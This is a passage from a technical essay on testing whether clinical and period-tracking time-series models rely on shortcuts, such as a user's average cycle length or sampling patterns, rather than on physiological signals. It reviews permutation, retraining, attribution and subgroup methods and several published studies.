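Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. They trained random forests on 200 examples, almost none of which combined a high value of one input with a low value of the other. Permuting the irrelevant input created many such combinations. The forests had to extrapolate to them, and the resulting predictions depended on both inputs, so the irrelevant one appeared important. Neural networks had the same problem, but linear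 regressions did not.

In these experiments, extrapolation made an input look more important than it was. If a network's predictions barely change even when its temperatures become absurd, the network therefore probably doesn't use them. A large change is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the signal. However, a network might treat a flat series as a sensor fault and fall back on the user's average, which for a regular user would look the same as never having used her temperatures.

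Permuting an input within groups of similar patients makes the altered data more realistic. A related method predicts one input from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among patients, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this method can still produce values outside the range of the data. They avoid this by first using each input's ranks to convert it to a normal distribution. Their method reproduces the original joint distribution if the converted inputs are jointly normal, which is a strong assumption for hospital data.

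Sood and Craven acknowledge that a whole time series is harder to model this way. Swapping complete signals between matched patients avoids much of the difficulty, because each series is a real recording and only its pairing with the other inputs is new. However, each additional summary makes a match harder to find. Naturally occurring conflict cases need no alteration, but they may be rare.

Another reply is to remove the input and retrain the model, so that the altered data are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant. A trained network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so lost information cannot explain most of the original drop.

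Retraining can therefore reveal that an alarming drop was partly an artefact, but the new network may use inputs that the original one ignored.

### Inputs that can replace one another

An input can seem unimportant because another input carries the same information. Suppose the ring also records heart rate, which rises after ovulation too, and the network averages the dates implied by heart rate and temperature. If developers swap only the temperatures in the earlier example, heart rate still implies day 28 and the network predicts day 31. The signal-following score is 0.5, even though the prediction depends only on the signals. Swapping both signals would give a score of 1.

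More realistic permutations don't solve this problem. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, conditional permutation and several forms of retraining all gave correlated inputs less importance than their effect on the outcome warranted. These methods measure what an input adds beyond the others, so two inputs with the same information can both appear unimportant. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing inputs in pairs and retraining. For a trained clinical model, the equivalent is to alter all the raw signals at once and then each one separately.

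Neighbouring measurements in one series can also replace each other. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores an observation's importance over a window of time. In simulations where Sood and Craven knew which inputs mattered, their window-based method found 93% of the relevant series, compared with 84% when they permuted one time point at a time.

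### What shuffling destroys

Shuffling the individual values of a signal removes short patterns along with long ones. In a pulse wave, it destroys the shape of every heartbeat. A cuffless blood pressure monitor would then probably predict poorly even if it used only the shape of an average beat and ignored every change during the day.

Developers can separate the two possibilities by shuffling longer blocks, for example by keeping each minute of the pulse wave intact and changing only the order of the minutes. If the predictions stay the same, the monitor does not depend on how the signal develops from one minute to the next. Trying several block lengths gives a rough idea of how long a pattern has to be before the monitor depends on it. The joins between blocks can create sudden jumps in the signal, so very short blocks bring back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

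### Five changes to intensive-care records

In *CLIR-BENCH*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on altered clinical time series. Their benchmark contains 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 500 intensive-care stays, such as what a patient's diastolic pressure was when the systolic pressure was lowest. Each question comes with a list of the measurements that determine the answer, so researchers can alter the rest of the record without changing the correct answer.

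They made five changes to the records:

| Change | Reported effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delete measurements that the answer does not need | −3.6 on recognising trends; some models improved |
| Insert long gaps without relevant measurements | Some models improved |
| Remove the timestamps | −3.2 for Qwen3.6; −6.6 on finding a value at a given event |
| Shift the timestamps of irrelevant measurements | −2.0 for Qwen3.6 |
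| Shuffle the measurements but keep each one's timestamp | −5.5 for Qwen3.6; −15.7 on summarising the record |

Unlike the shuffle described earlier, the one in the last row kept each measurement's timestamp, so a model could in principle have restored the original order. The drop shows that the models depended on how the record was laid out, but it isn't evidence that they tracked the course of the illness.

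Qwen3.5 and the forecasting models sometimes became more accurate after the researchers deleted irrelevant measurements or inserted gaps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to "shortcut relief", meaning that the change removed a misleading cue. That is plausible, but deleting measurements also leaves less data to search. Some of the gains may also be chance, because these models answered only about 25% to 27% of the original questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

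Average accuracy also hid many changes in individual answers. After the deletions, the forecasting models changed their answers in 54.6% of cases and went from right to wrong, or the reverse, in 28.5%. Guessing at random each time would give 75% and 37.5%, so the models were more consistent than chance but far from stable.

In a separate test, Nie and colleagues edited the decisive measurements so that the correct answer changed. Fewer than 1.2% of the models' answers flipped as they should have. The models may not have simply ignored the measurements, because a model that did so would also keep its answers after irrelevant edits, and the models' stability under those edits was only about 25% or lower. Both measures may count only correct answers, in which case the models' low accuracy would explain part of the result.

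The best model in the study, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 50.15% of the original questions correctly. Nie and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, so these results may not apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

### Attribution scores

Attribution methods give each input a score for its contribution to a prediction. Gradient methods measure how the prediction responds to tiny changes in an input. Occlusion replaces part of the input with a fixed value, and permutation swaps it with values from elsewhere in the data. Developers often display the scores as a heatmap, with time along one axis and the measurements along the other.

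*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) compared 14 interpretability methods on a network that predicted circulatory failure every five minutes. For a week in intensive care, the network's input was 231 features at 2,016 time points. Gradient methods attributed most of the prediction to the current time point and almost none to the preceding hours. Permuting one value at a time produced heatmaps that looked like random noise. Many methods' heatmaps also changed considerably between two predictions five minutes apart, although both patients in the study were already in circulatory failure.

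Redundancy probably explains part of this. If heart rate is 110 at noon and 111 five minutes later, changing one of those values has little effect, even if the network relies heavily on heart rate. Hooker and Mentch point out a further weakness of gradients, which is that if a network responds only when an input crosses a threshold, and none of the patients' values are close to that threshold, the gradient is small everywhere. For example, if an alarm depends on whether blood pressure is below 65 mmHg, blood pressure could get a gradient score of zero for a patient at 80.

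Some occlusion and permutation heatmaps showed nonzero importance for measurements taken after the time of prediction. Yadav and Subbian had built the network so that later measurements could not affect earlier predictions. Those scores should therefore have been zero, and the nonzero values probably came from the attribution method or its software.

Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn which parts of the input to hide. Two of these, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, produced smoother heatmaps, with higher scores shortly before circulatory failure began. But DynaMask rewards smoothness, so the smoothness of its heatmaps is not independent evidence that they describe the network correctly. The network might respond abruptly. The comparison was also visual and covered only two patients, and nobody knew which measurements the network used.

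Larger tests of attribution methods also have problems. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and found that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this benchmark persistently favours blurry heatmaps, so a method may rank well partly because its heatmaps are blurry.

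Attribution scores still help developers choose what to test next. If the recording date or the hours without a measurement score highly, developers can alter those inputs and see whether the predictions change. But a high total score for temperature does not show that a period app tracks ovulation, because the network may be using only the user's usual temperature or the cycle length it recovers from past months. Developers could distinguish these explanations by swapping in a late temperature rise from another user with the same average temperature.

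## Comparing regular and irregular patients

Swapping a late temperature rise into a regular user's record creates an artificial conflict between her average cycle length and her temperature signal. Irregular users' records already contain such conflicts, so developers can also test a period app by comparing the two groups. An app that relies on average cycle length should do well for users whose past cycles were similar in length, but for other users it should lose most of its advantage over making the same guess for everyone.

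The expected loss can be large. Suppose users' average cycle lengths have a standard deviation of 3 days, cycles vary around those averages by 1.5 days for regular users and 6 days for irregular ones, and the app averages each user's last four cycles. For regular users, predicting the population mean has an expected squared error of 9 + 2.25 = 11.25, and the four-cycle average reduces this to 2.25 × 1.25, or about 2.8. For irregular users, the population mean has an error of 9 + 36 = 45 and the four-cycle average has the same error, 36 × 1.25 = 45, so using their history doesn't improve the prediction.

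Lower accuracy for irregular users doesn't prove that an app relies on a shortcut. Their temperatures may be uninformative, perhaps because these users often don't ovulate. Developers also need to know how accurate other models are for the same users.

### How a pooled score picks the wrong model

In an invented example, a developer has to choose between three models for an app. Nine in ten users are regular. The mean absolute errors, in days, are:

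| Model | Regular users (90%) | Irregular users (10%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 1.20 | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Full model (summary and signal) | 1.15 | 4.70 | 1.51 |
| Signal alone | 1.60 | 2.50 | 1.69 |

The full model has the lowest pooled error, so the developer releases it. Its error for irregular users is 4.7 days, compared with 2.5 days for a model given only temperatures. The full model received the same temperatures, so it must have made too little use of them for these users. The pooled error doesn't reveal this because nine in ten users are regular, and the full model's 0.45-day advantage for them outweighs the 2.2 days it loses on the rest.

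The ranking would reverse in favour of the signal model if irregular users made up more than about 17% of the total, or if the models were compared on squared error. If the errors in each group are normal and centred on zero, the pooled root mean squared error is about 2.3 days for the full model and 2.1 for the signal model.

The developer could do better than either model alone by using the full model for regular users and the signal model for irregular ones, which would bring the pooled error down to about 1.29 days. The app can do this because it has each user's past cycles before it makes a prediction. Giving irregular users more weight in training might also help, but the developer first has to notice the problem.

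### Forming and reading the groups

Developers should group users by how much their past cycles varied rather than by the length of the cycle they want to predict. If a user who averages 28 days has a 40-day cycle, any forecast near her average will be about 12 days off. The summary model will therefore show large errors on a group of long cycles, even if nothing in the data indicated that those cycles would be long.

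Excluding cycles by length makes average performance look too good. *A comparison of methods to predict ovulation day* (Anderson, Rollo and colleagues, 2025) followed eight professional footballers for three cycles each. Most of the analysis used only cycles of 21 to 35 days with hormonal evidence of ovulation. This removed six of the 24 cycles and reduced the standard deviation of cycle length from 5.7 to 2.4 days. Two of the six had both a positive ovulation test and a sustained rise in progesterone, and were excluded only because they lasted more than 35 days. The restriction may suit a study of hormones, but in a test of a period app it would remove the late ovulations for which temperature should be most useful.

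Past variability is only an estimate. Short records or forgotten entries put some regular users in the irregular group, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Requiring at least six past cycles would group users more accurately, but developers would have to report results for new users separately.

Within each group, a model's error should be compared with that of the personal baseline, because irregular users are harder for any model to predict. In the invented example, even the signal model has a larger error for irregular users than for regular ones. But for the irregular group, the signal model removes 48% of the summary's error, while the full model removes 2%.

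The results for each group should also include the number of users and a 95% confidence interval. Suppose the difference between the signal model and the full model varies across irregular users with a standard deviation of 4 days. With 100 irregular users, the interval around the average difference of 2.2 days runs from about 1.4 to 3.0. With six irregular users, all that a study of 60 people would contain, it runs from about −2 to 6.4, which is too wide to show which model is better.

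### How well the average predicts the next period

The largest test of the average covers 186,108 users of the app Clue. *A generative, predictive model for menstrual cycle lengths* (Li, Urteaga and colleagues, 2021) used each person's first ten cycles to predict the length of the eleventh. The models received only cycle lengths, so the results show how well a user's history predicts cycle length without a signal.

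More elaborate models predicted cycle length only slightly better than the user's own mean. The root mean squared error was 7.50 days for the mean, 7.40 for an LSTM and 7.38 for the team's statistical model, which allows for forgotten entries. Shuffling the order of each user's past cycles did not significantly change that model's performance. This is consistent with the idea that the typical cycle length and how much it varies contain most of the useful information in a user's history of cycle lengths.

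Errors rose with the user's median difference in length between consecutive cycles. When that difference was zero, the median error was 1.5 days, but the root mean squared error was 6.15 days because a few users had failed to log their last period. If the other errors were roughly normal, recording a 29-day cycle as 58 days for about 4% of users would be enough to produce this figure. Comparing the groups by root mean squared error alone would make the most regular users seem almost as hard to predict as everyone else.

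Li and colleagues break down the errors in predicted cycle lengths by regularity, but they don't do the same for the personal mean. Their results therefore confirm that irregular users are harder to predict, but not that a better model helps them more than regular ones.

The models did differ in accuracy late in a cycle. Among cycles still open on day 40, the error was 21.9 days for the personal mean and 11.8 for the team's model. The personal mean is a poor baseline by then because it usually predicts a date that has already passed. Two adjustments that use no information about ovulation explain the improvement. Accounting for the elapsed days reduced the error to 14.8 days, and allowing for forgotten entries reduced it to 11.8.

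Sports teams often use published equations to predict players' periods. *Assessing the accuracy, reliability, and validity of menstrual cycle phase tracking equations* (Greenwalt, Ansdell and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on 11 professional footballers over a 275-day season. All five had a mean absolute error of 6 days in predicting the next period, and the paper concludes that none is better than the others.

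The equations could hardly have differed. Each one estimates the lengths of the two phases, and adding the phases together gives a prediction for the whole cycle. For one of them, with L as the player's past cycle length, the sum is

(0.767L − 7.556) + (0.233L + 7.561) = L + 0.005

Two of the other equations also reduce to L, one to L − 1 and one to 0.967L. The paper describes L as the player's average cycle length in three equations and the length of her latest cycle in two. But the errors had the same standard deviation, 6.41 days, for four of the five equations, which suggests that the study used the same L throughout and in effect tested one personal baseline five times.

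Greenwalt and colleagues also found that the prediction error rose by 1.10 days for each extra day of cycle length, and they advise caution with long cycles. If the error is actual minus predicted length, and the length is that of the cycle being predicted, a slope near 1 is almost automatic. For example, if the equation always predicted 28 days, the error would rise by one day for each extra day the cycle lasted. The advice may be sound, but the slope isn't evidence that the cycles of players with irregular histories are harder to predict.

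### What temperature adds for irregular users

The validation of the Oura ring did group cycles by past variability. Thigpen and colleagues sorted 975 of their cycles by the user's median change between consecutive cycles over the previous six months. Errors in dating ovulation differed greatly between users, which the overall figures don't show. The errors below are in days, with standard errors.

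| Median change | Cycles | Calendar method | Temperature method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 days | 648 | 2.51 ± 0.08 | 1.23 ± 0.05 | 51% |
| 4 to 7 days | 210 | 3.48 ± 0.22 | 1.23 ± 0.08 | 65% |
| More than 7 days | 117 | 6.63 ± 0.65 | 1.48 ± 0.14 | 78% |

The calendar method performs much worse for less regular users, while the temperature method performs about the same. The temperature signal is therefore most useful for users whose average is least reliable.

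Missed ovulations change this only slightly. In the most irregular group, the temperature method found no ovulation in 6% of cycles, and the app then uses the calendar method instead. If the calendar method's error in those cycles is the group's usual 6.63 days, the combined error is about 1.8 days.

A more serious problem is that the temperature method used information that the calendar method did not. It rejects any ovulation date that implies a luteal phase shorter than 7 or longer than 17 days, and for a finished cycle it checks this using the date of the next period. A calendar method with that date could count back from the next period instead of forward from the previous one. Luteal phases in the Natural Cycles data had a standard deviation of 2.4 days, so counting back would be wrong by about 1.9 days on average. It should also work nearly as well for irregular users, since most of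 the variation in their cycles comes before ovulation.

The footballers' hormone tests support that estimate. Anderson and colleagues calculated ovulation from the length of each finished cycle, and the differences between their estimates and a urine test had a standard deviation of about 2.2 days. Compared with that method, the ring would reduce the error for irregular users by roughly a fifth, not by 78%. The ring has a larger advantage when a user is still waiting for her period and can't count back, but the published errors don't isolate that situation. The study also included only cycles with a positive ovulation test, so its results don't cover irregular users who did not ovulate.

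Predicting ovulation is harder than dating it afterwards. In *Tracking of menstrual cycles and prediction of the fertile window*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2022) gave women in Shanghai an ear thermometer and a wristband that recorded heart rate, and confirmed ovulation with ultrasound and blood tests. One model predicted whether a day fell in the fertile window (the day of ovulation and the five days before it), and another predicted days of menstruation. The researchers trained both models on 68 women with regular cycles and tested them on 21 other women with regular cycles and 25 with irregular cycles.

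| Outcome | Measure | Regular women | Irregular women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile window | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fertile window | Fertile days detected | 69.3% | 21.0% |
| Fertile window | Days classified correctly | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Menstruation | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Menstruation | Menstrual days detected | 70.7% | 36.3% |
| Menstruation | Days classified correctly | 89.6% | 75.9% |

For women with irregular cycles, the fertile-window model was less accurate than an app that never predicted a fertile day. The reported percentages imply that about 17% of these women's days were fertile, so such an app would have been right about 83% of the time.

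This pattern would be expected from a model that had learned when regular women usually ovulate. Temperatures were similar in the two groups, with no significant difference in any phase of the cycle. But the sustained rise in temperature comes after the fertile window has closed. In regular women, temperature was only 0.04 °C higher in the fertile window than just before it, and it rose by a further 0.18 °C afterwards. Temperature therefore adds little to timing when predicting fertile days in advance. It may have been close to redundant for this task, so the model did not necessarily ignore useful information.

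The lack of women with irregular cycles in the training data is probably not the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues also trained a model on such women, and it detected 35.8% of their fertile days, the same share as the model trained on women with regular cycles. The share was lower in the main results, at 21.0%, perhaps because the test cases differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The grouping is another weakness. Yu and colleagues called a woman irregular if her usual cycle was shorter than 25 days or longer than 35. A woman whose cycle always lasted 38 days would count as irregular, although her own average would predict her next period perfectly. Half of the 50 irregular women they recruited dropped out of the analysis, compared with 14 of the 103 regular ones. The study also had no personal baseline for either group.

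### Regular users in unusual months

Sorting people by past variability misses the regular user who ovulates late once a year. Suppose the average and the temperatures give clearly different dates in one cycle in twelve for regular users and in half of all cycles for irregular users. If nine in ten users are regular, 7.5% of all cycles are conflicts from regular users and 5% are conflicts from irregular users. A comparison of the two groups would therefore put most of the conflicts in the group where the app appears to work well.

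Developers therefore need to examine conflict cases separately and select them using only the inputs. For example, they could select every cycle in which the temperature is still flat five days after the user's usual ovulation day. If they instead selected the cycles that turned out to be late, an app that added a week to every forecast would appear accurate.

The signal will sometimes be wrong in these cases. A loose ring can also produce a flat temperature record, and the period may then arrive on time. If the average is closer in four conflict cases out of ten, always following the temperature is also a mistake. Developers should report how often each input was closer, along with the errors of the personal baseline, the signal model and the full model on the same cases.

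### Planting a conflict in the training data

Researchers can also create conflict cases on purpose, so they know which input is misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with the pattern of which measurements a record contains in *Domain Generalization Under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*.

The controlled experiment used a fifth of each movement recording from six everyday activities. Each activity had its own sampling pattern, which could serve as a shortcut. In the version with full published results, the link between pattern and activity had a strength of 0.9, where 1/6 is chance. In the test data, the pattern agreed with the activity, was neutral, or pointed to a different activity.

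The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four training methods. The last column is calculated from the others for a test set in which the pattern agrees in 90% of cases and conflicts in 10%.

| Training method | Pattern agrees | Neutral | Pattern conflicts | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0 | 58.0 | 42.6 | 88.9 |
| Diversify | 98.1 | 56.8 | 41.3 | 92.4 |
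| ManyDG | 93.6 | 59.2 | 44.9 | 88.7 |
| PRISM | 92.3 | 65.0 | 49.1 | 88.0 |

PRISM, the team's own method, is the most accurate when the pattern is misleading but the least accurate on the mixture. A developer whose test data resembled the training data would choose Diversify, just as the developer of the hypothetical app chose the full model.

Kim and colleagues tested twelve existing domain-generalisation methods, including Diversify and ManyDG. Their accuracy on conflict cases ranged from 30.3% to 44.9%, and the best improved on ordinary training by about two percentage points. This is probably because the link between pattern and activity was the same in every training group and reversed only in the test data, so a method that searches for stable rules would not filter it out. By the same logic, adding more hospitals to a clinical dataset will help only if their testing habits differ.

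PRISM first trains one network to fill in hidden values and another to reproduce the sampling pattern, both without labels. For each labelled example, it then randomly removes more measurements in four different ways and trains on the version with the highest loss. Its accuracy was still 43 points lower on conflicting patterns than on agreeing ones. Its predictions followed the misleading pattern about as often as those of a model trained the ordinary way, so the improvement probably came from better use of the measurements rather than less reliance on the shortcut.

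Kim and colleagues also studied death in hospital, using 30,674 records from the intensive-care database eICU. The sampling pattern alone predicted death well above chance, but considerably less well in a US region that the model had not trained on. With all the data, PRISM had an average AUROC of 0.825 in new regions, compared with 0.797 for ordinary training. Kim and colleagues did not separate agreeing from conflicting cases here, so these results show that a shortcut was available but not whether any model used it.

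Hospital records contain natural conflicts between the sampling pattern and the measured values, such as a patient with frequent tests but normal results, or one with few tests but alarming results. A developer could look for these conflicts by training one model on the sampling pattern and another on the values. The second model is hard to build because a series of values also reveals when staff took the measurements.

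### Changing how strongly a model encodes a summary

These comparisons all keep the model fixed and vary the patients or the test cases, whereas shortcut testing (ShorT), which Brown and colleagues used for their chest X-ray and acne results, varies the model.

Developers add a second output to the network to predict the patient's age. During training, they multiply the gradient from this output by a chosen factor. A positive factor increases the information about age in the inner layers, and a negative factor reduces it. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five random seeds, which gave 125 models for each task.

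They then froze each model's inner layers and trained a simple predictor of age on them to measure how strongly the model encoded age. The predictor's error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the mean. They also measured how much each model's true and false positive rates changed with age. If this gap narrows as the models encode age less strongly, the encoding probably contributes to it.

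For fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between the age predictor's error and the gap was −0.22 with the original training data (p = 0.016). It strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers selected training data in which patients with fluid were about 11 years older than the others, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages. The strength of the age encoding alone predicted poorly how much performance varied with age. Among models with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the data with the 11-year difference.

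In another test, on enlarged hearts, the gap between Black and White patients was larger when models encoded race more strongly. Some models narrowed that gap without losing accuracy.

The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues' reading of it as a gap without a shortcut suggests. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), almost the same as the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays, although only the X-ray result reached the usual threshold for significance.

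For a time series, the second output would have to predict the patient's own average, such as her usual cycle length, instead of age. If the model also receives that average as an input column, developers would have to remove the column or add varying amounts of noise to it, because changing the signal branch does not affect a number that enters at the final layers.

The main output should probably predict the departure from the average. When averages explain 80% of the variance in the outcome, a network that cannot encode them predicts badly for everyone. The gap between regular and irregular patients could then narrow only because predictions for regular patients got worse.

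The gap between regular and irregular patients also needs a new definition, because irregular patients have larger errors under any model. Developers should instead measure user lift within each group, or on conflict cases. If the model uses a shortcut, weakening the encoding would raise the lift for irregular patients and leave the lift for regular patients about the same. If both lifts fall, the network probably needed the average to interpret the signal.

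Brown and colleagues warn that the method can mislead when a subgroup is small. Irregular patients usually form a small subgroup. Training more models does not solve this, because every model is tested on the same few patients, and one faulty record could shift the results of all 125 models in the same direction. Developers would have to resample the patients and recalculate the correlation each time to see how much it depends on particular people.
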